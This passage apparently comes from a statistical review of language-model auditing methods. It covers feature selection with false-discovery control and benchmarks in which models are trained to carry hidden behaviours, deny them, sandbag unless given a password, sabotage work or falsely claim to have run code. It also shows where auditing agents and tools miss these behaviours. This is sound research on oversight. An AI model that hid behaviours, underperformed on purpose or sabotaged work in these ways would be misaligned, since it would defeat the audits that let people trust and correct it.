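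Selection inflates the estimated effects of individual features, as it does for flagged models, and strict thresholds make this worse. Suppose a feature is just strong enough for a single test to detect with 80% power. With the same inputs and a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests, the auditor would find it only 1.5% of the time, and the estimated effect would then be about twice the true one. With five times the inputs, the estimate would be only about 6% too large (own calculations). *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* found extreme inflation in brain recordings. In samples of 30 people, where power was about 10%, 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. An auditor should therefore estimate a feature's effect from inputs that were not used to select it.

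Enkhbayar also reads too much into the rejected features. He concludes that 75% of the 512 carry no relevant signal, but a feature can miss the threshold because the test lacked power. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If useless features are split evenly between positive and negative W, at most about 360 were useless, which leaves at least 150 with some signal (own calculation). He is also wrong to suggest that the features with the most negative W are "misleading". Under the method's assumptions, half of all useless features should have a negative W, and the method uses them to estimate the number of errors.

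A feature is "useless" here if it doesn't help to predict the label when the regression already has the other 511. If two features respond identically to the word "awful", neither adds anything to the other, and the method may reject both. A selected feature might predict the label only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 features that the activity filter removed.

For an audit, those removed features are the biggest problem. One of the ten highest-ranked features had an average activation of 0.098 and was active in 6.5% of inputs, so it averaged about 1.5 when active. A feature active in one input in 1,000 would need an activation of 98 to have the same overall average (own calculations). If a hidden defect depends on a feature that is rarely active, the filter will probably remove it before testing.

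Even if such a feature survived the filter, the method couldn't report it alone. The numerator in the threshold rule is at least 1, so at q = 10% the method reports either no features or at least ten. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) calls this the threshold phenomenon, notes that it applies even when several features would easily pass a Bonferroni correction, and proposes a modified method that reduces the problem. Benjamini–Hochberg has no such minimum and can report just one of the 512 features if its p-value is below about 0.0002.

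### Testing the words of an input

Researchers had already controlled the false discovery rate when explaining models' predictions, but they tested parts of the input rather than internal units. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests whether replacing a word or image patch with a plausible alternative changes the output more than chance would explain. Its randomisation test replaces each part K times, ranks the original output among the results to get a p-value, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Its one-shot test replaces each part once and applies the threshold rule from knockoffs to the differences in output.

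They evaluated both tests on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. The table shows results for the one-sided versions with a target FDR of 20%.

| Features and model | FDR, randomisation | Power, randomisation | FDR, one-shot | Power, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Correlated, neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
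| Independent, model with thresholds | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Correlated, model with thresholds | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The FDR stayed close to or below its target throughout, but power ranged from 98% to zero. An audit can therefore control its false discoveries and still find none of the features that matter. The low power of the randomisation test in the third row may be partly due to its p-value floor. With K = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so with 100 features the procedure selects none unless at least five reach that floor (own calculation).

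The floor makes the randomisation test impractical for long lists. Burns and colleagues also explained BERT's sentiment predictions on 1,000 film reviews containing 95,518 words. The randomisation test would have to replace a word about 637,000 times for that word to pass on its own at an FDR of 15% (own calculation). They used the one-shot test instead, which selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible" and "wonderful".

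Their proof for the one-shot test covers only independent features. For many inputs with dependent features, the proven limit on the FDR is the target times the number of features per input. With about 96 words per review, that limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing (own calculation). The replacements can also cause errors. In a photo of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky because the program that filled the gap had produced something unrealistic. Like the normal dummies for SAE features, a poor replacement gives the test a wrong baseline for unimportant features.

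### Whether selected features change behaviour

The labels in Enkhbayar's study describe the reviews, not the model's answers. A selected feature therefore predicts the sentiment of a text, but the model may not use it. Features of a network with random weights can also predict sentiment. Replacing the label with the model's own answer wouldn't fully solve this. Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so almost every input changes it slightly, and a test for any dependence at all would flag nearly all of them.

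Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that no score calculated from observed activations and answers can generally determine what an intervention will do. In a simple example, two features always have the same value, but the model reads only the second. Both predict the output perfectly, yet changing the first has no effect. An auditor can't tell the two apart from observations alone, however many inputs they run.

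The researchers tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, with 11 tasks such as naming a country's capital. They first selected features with FDFI, which scores how important a feature is for predicting the log-probability the model gives the correct answer and allows for correlation between features, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% within each task. They then used gradients to estimate how switching off each feature would change that log-probability. Of the 756 statistically significant pairs of feature and task, 208, more than a quarter, had almost no estimated effect, at most 0.001 standard deviations (own calculation from the published counts).

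Guo and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing up to ten features per task, then switched off each set on new prompts. The table shows the average size of the change in log-probability, in standard deviations, calculated for this report from the published differences.

| Basis for choosing features | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect estimated from gradients | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
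| FDFI with Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Features chosen by the rank test, a standard way of finding features linked to a behaviour, had 6 to 46% of the effect of those chosen by gradients. The gradient method had an advantage because it selects features for exactly the effect that the experiment measures. It did better than FDFI in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task, but its lead is uncertain. The confidence interval, which allows for a different choice of tasks, runs from −0.18 to 1.44 and so includes zero. The team also designed this comparison after seeing its overall results.

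Gradients take little enough compute for an initial screening, because one backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of changing every feature. The auditor could then switch off the most promising features on new prompts and correct for multiple testing only across that shorter list. However, the estimates describe small changes, and when the researchers pushed a feature by five times its maximum activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most pairs.

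This screening can also miss rare features. Guo and colleagues analysed only features whose activation frequency fell within a chosen range, which left 648 of 131,072 for the larger Gemma model. An auditor who tested every feature would still need inputs that activate the rare ones, because switching off a feature has no effect on inputs where it is inactive.

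## Language models with hidden behaviours

An auditor who knows which features affect a model's answers still has to work out what is wrong with the model. Researchers test whether auditors can do this by planting a hidden behaviour in a language model and asking auditors who don't know the behaviour to name it. Each audit supplies one observation, a success or a failure, however many inputs and features the auditors examine.

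Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game like this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Three of four teams discovered this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Even if the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals, an exact test of whether access helped would give p = 1/4, because each team was equally likely to be the one that failed if access made no difference. To reach 0.05, the game would have needed at least six teams, with all three that had access succeeding and all three that lacked it failing (own calculation). All four teams investigated the same model, so the game shows that such an audit can succeed but not how often it would succeed on other models.

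### Repeating the audit with an AI agent

Sheshadri's team replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good denials alone or with a stricter method, KTO, that also penalised confessions. Combining each behaviour with each way of planting it and each kind of denial training gave 56 models.

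The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target and can use one additional tool. It ends by listing ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a second language model judges that at least one matches the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
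| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In the batch versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time and returns all the results to the agent. These tools worked mainly on models trained on documents. With the tool that continues raw text in batches, the agent succeeded in about 85% of audits of those models, but in 31% of audits of models trained on conversations (own calculation from the published averages).

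Five tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens (which translates mid-model activations into the words they make more likely). For document-trained models with the milder denial training, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for conversation-trained models with the same denial training, and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points for the two groups with KTO training. Over all 56 models, their average effect was less than half a point (own calculation).

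### Evidence the agent did not use

Some tools provided useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In a model that cheats on programming tests, for example, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for continuing raw text one prompt at a time, it never used it.

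A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false leads. An audit's power is the chance that a tool reveals the defect multiplied by the chance that the auditor then recognises it. If a tool reveals 80% of defects and the auditor recognises half of those, the power is 40%.

The team chose settings using 12 of the 56 models, so the results may slightly favour the tools it tuned most carefully. The paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder helping is one of these 12, a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that model's behaviour in eight of 16 audits with the autoencoder and one of 16 without it.

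### The smallest difference that 56 models can show

With 896 audits per tool, the results are precise for these particular models. If only the agent's runs vary, the difference between two tools has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points (own calculation). But an auditor wants to know which tool would work on a new defect, and the study includes only 14 behaviours to generalise from.

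A tool can make one hidden behaviour easier to detect and another harder. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but its successes in identifying excessive concern about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

Suppose a tool's effect has a standard deviation of 30 points across models, and a correlation of 0.5 between models that share a behaviour. The margin of error for new behaviours is then about 14 points. The three batch tools still beat ordinary chat, but their ranking is uncertain, and the 13-point drop from honesty steering could be due to chance. The next table shows the smallest difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power, using one average per behaviour (own calculation).

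| Correlation between models that share a behaviour | Effects vary by 20 points | Effects vary by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 13 points | 19 points |
| 1 | 16 points | 24 points |

Comparing 12 tools with ordinary chat and applying a Bonferroni correction would raise these minimum detectable differences by almost half. More runs per model would lower them only a little. A benchmark with 56 different behaviours, each planted in one model, could detect a difference of about 11 points, compared with 19 points for AuditBench. With four models per behaviour, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 46 behaviours, or 184 models (own calculations, assuming effects that vary by 30 points and a correlation of 0.5).

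Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. That result is compatible with a true success rate between 35% and 93% (own calculation).

### Whether the planted behaviour is present

If planting a behaviour fails, an auditor who finds nothing is right, but the benchmark counts the result as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each of the 56 Llama models in 50 scenarios, and every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, though they did not require a minimum difference.

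Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) preregistered a stricter test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the original Qwen's also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed.

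The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves, defer to users and favour Russia. The same training can work better on one base model than on another, so these failures don't show that half of the 56 Llama models are faulty. A model can also fail because the original Qwen already behaves in a similar way. That would also make it harder to measure how well audits work, since an auditor who guesses "flattery" may be describing an ordinary language model. In the Llama version, the agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion, among other behaviours, through chat alone.

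Kane and colleagues used the seven models to test a new auditing method. They trained a small, random share of the adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had a related tendency to learn it more easily. When they trained 10 to 20% of the parameters, all seven models learned more than the original Qwen did. Seven successes out of seven are still compatible with a power as low as 65% (own calculation). The method also requires the auditor to suspect the right kind of behaviour in advance.

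### The same behaviour, planted differently

An audit's chance of finding a behaviour depends on how the model was trained to have it, even when the behaviour is clearly present. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with about a billion parameters to have three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often, usually within six percentage points. They also trained 96 "student" models to copy the answers of models with the behaviours.

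An investigator with an activation oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in students. For students of models trained on preferences between pairs of answers, the rate was 5.6%. If each query succeeded independently at these rates, an auditor would need 6, 17 and 52 queries respectively for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer (own calculation). The auditor would also have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

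Retraining with the data in a different order changed the results much less than using a different training method did, although the team tested this on only one behaviour. Rerunning one training method therefore cannot show how much results vary between methods. In AuditBench, too, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor who estimates power from models trained with one method could be badly wrong about a defect that arose in another way.

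The strongest results in Szablewski and colleagues also generally required the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have.

### False alarms on sound models

AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because every target has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. It also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed by luck. An agent that submitted the same ten guesses for every target would score 29% if they covered four of the 14 behaviours (own calculation). Researchers could check for lucky guesses without running new audits, by counting how often the agent names a behaviour such as animal welfare for the 52 models without it. Szablewski and colleagues did a similar check, scoring each model against the other planted behaviours, and found very few accidental matches for activation oracles.

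Measuring false alarms requires some sound models among those audited. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared the three sound models and two that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The team also gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using prompts, transcripts and linear probes.

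The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also responded to the distracting habits. In a second phase, when they could train the models, the auditors found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too.

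Three false alarms out of three imply a false-alarm rate of at least 37% for sound models designed to look suspicious. Ordinary sound models would probably cause fewer false alarms. The overall result is less informative, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get at most one of five right 19% of the time (own calculations). Taylor and colleagues write that ten models (five of them from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few for statistical guarantees.

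Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result on an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two sound versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversation transcripts per model without using the models' internals. A researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. If the researcher had known that there were three saboteurs, a random guess would have been right one time in ten. With only two sound models, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% (own calculations).

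Working alone, the agent exposed only one saboteur. Its reports on individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost the evidence when it averaged or summarised thousands of transcripts. Averages are poor at detecting rare failures, and the researcher avoided this problem by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

The choice of reference model also mattered, because both sound versions behaved worse than the Claude model that Anthropic had released. If the released model had been the reference, the agent's average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs but also made the two sound versions look suspicious. The table shows how few sound models these studies included.

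| Study | Flawed targets | Sound targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 0 | – |
| Szablewski and colleagues | 156 usable | 0 | – |
| Kane and colleagues, AuditBench models | 7 | 1 | No threshold set |
| Kane and colleagues, own models | 5 | 5 | No threshold set |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 |

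The sound models should have had similar training to the flawed ones, as with Trojan detectors, because planting a behaviour can leave accidental traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught many of their KTO models to write the user's next message after their own answer, so they corrected the data and retrained the models. The five sound models that Kane and colleagues trained themselves are useful controls because they learned from the same kinds of prompt as the flawed ones, but always with good answers. In all five pairs, the flawed model learned the suspected behaviour more readily than the sound one, which would happen by chance one time in 32 (own calculation).

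### Predicting answers instead of naming behaviours

An audit can also measure how much a tool improves predictions of what the model will do. This gives a score for every prediction, so small benefits are easier to detect. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

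An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The paper proves a limit on how much a tool can help:

$$0 \leq \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Acc* is the best achievable accuracy, D is the set of observed decisions, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. On the right, I is the information W adds about the decision Y on a new input X, given D, V and X. If the model has explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

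In the experiment, agents that could ask for a truthful explanation did at least as well as those with internal tools. When explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients respond to the fields that determine the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which fields and values are in the input.

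AuditBench, with 56 models, would be too small to detect such gains. If a tool's benefit varied by 15 points between models and the models were independent, an audit could detect an average gain of about 3 points with the 240 models in each explanation group, but only about 6 points or more with 56 (own calculation). However, the 720 models cover only three kinds of decision, so the results may not hold for others.

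### Whether results from planted behaviours transfer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched a language model's answers for something odd, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program because two parameters were called "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one.

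The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. In the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false ones by at most 15. A second language model estimated the probability of each claim, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that read Gemma's activations. One such tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing true from false claims.

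| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Low power probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. If the AUROCs with and without a tool have a correlation of 0.8, a test with this many claims can detect an improvement of about 0.02. Up to four claims come from the same investigation, but even if those were completely redundant, the detectable improvement would be about 0.04 (own calculations). The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

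Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. Planting a narrow behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, and an auditor can look for it. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so the relevant concept looks normal in the activations. The auditor has to discover that this concept caused the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included such a link for only three of 479 true claims.

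They contrast their result with a clear benefit from similar tools on planted behaviours, but AuditBench supports this contrast only for some models, since its internal tools had almost no effect on average. The tasks also differ, since one is to predict the effect of an edit and the other is to find an unknown defect. The predictors also could not intervene on the activations, though doing so might have revealed causes. Which evidence is relevant to the bank's auditor depends on how the bias arose. If someone deliberately trained the model to reject certain names, the bias would resemble a planted behaviour, but a bias learned from years of ordinary loan decisions might leave a less conspicuous trace.

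Kane and colleagues report more encouraging results on natural behaviours. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so in single answers using a smaller share of its parameters than two other language models needed. Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, learned to make this false claim more readily than to insult users or recommend hard drugs. But each comparison had only two controls, so a rank test could not give a p-value below 1/3 for either (own calculation).
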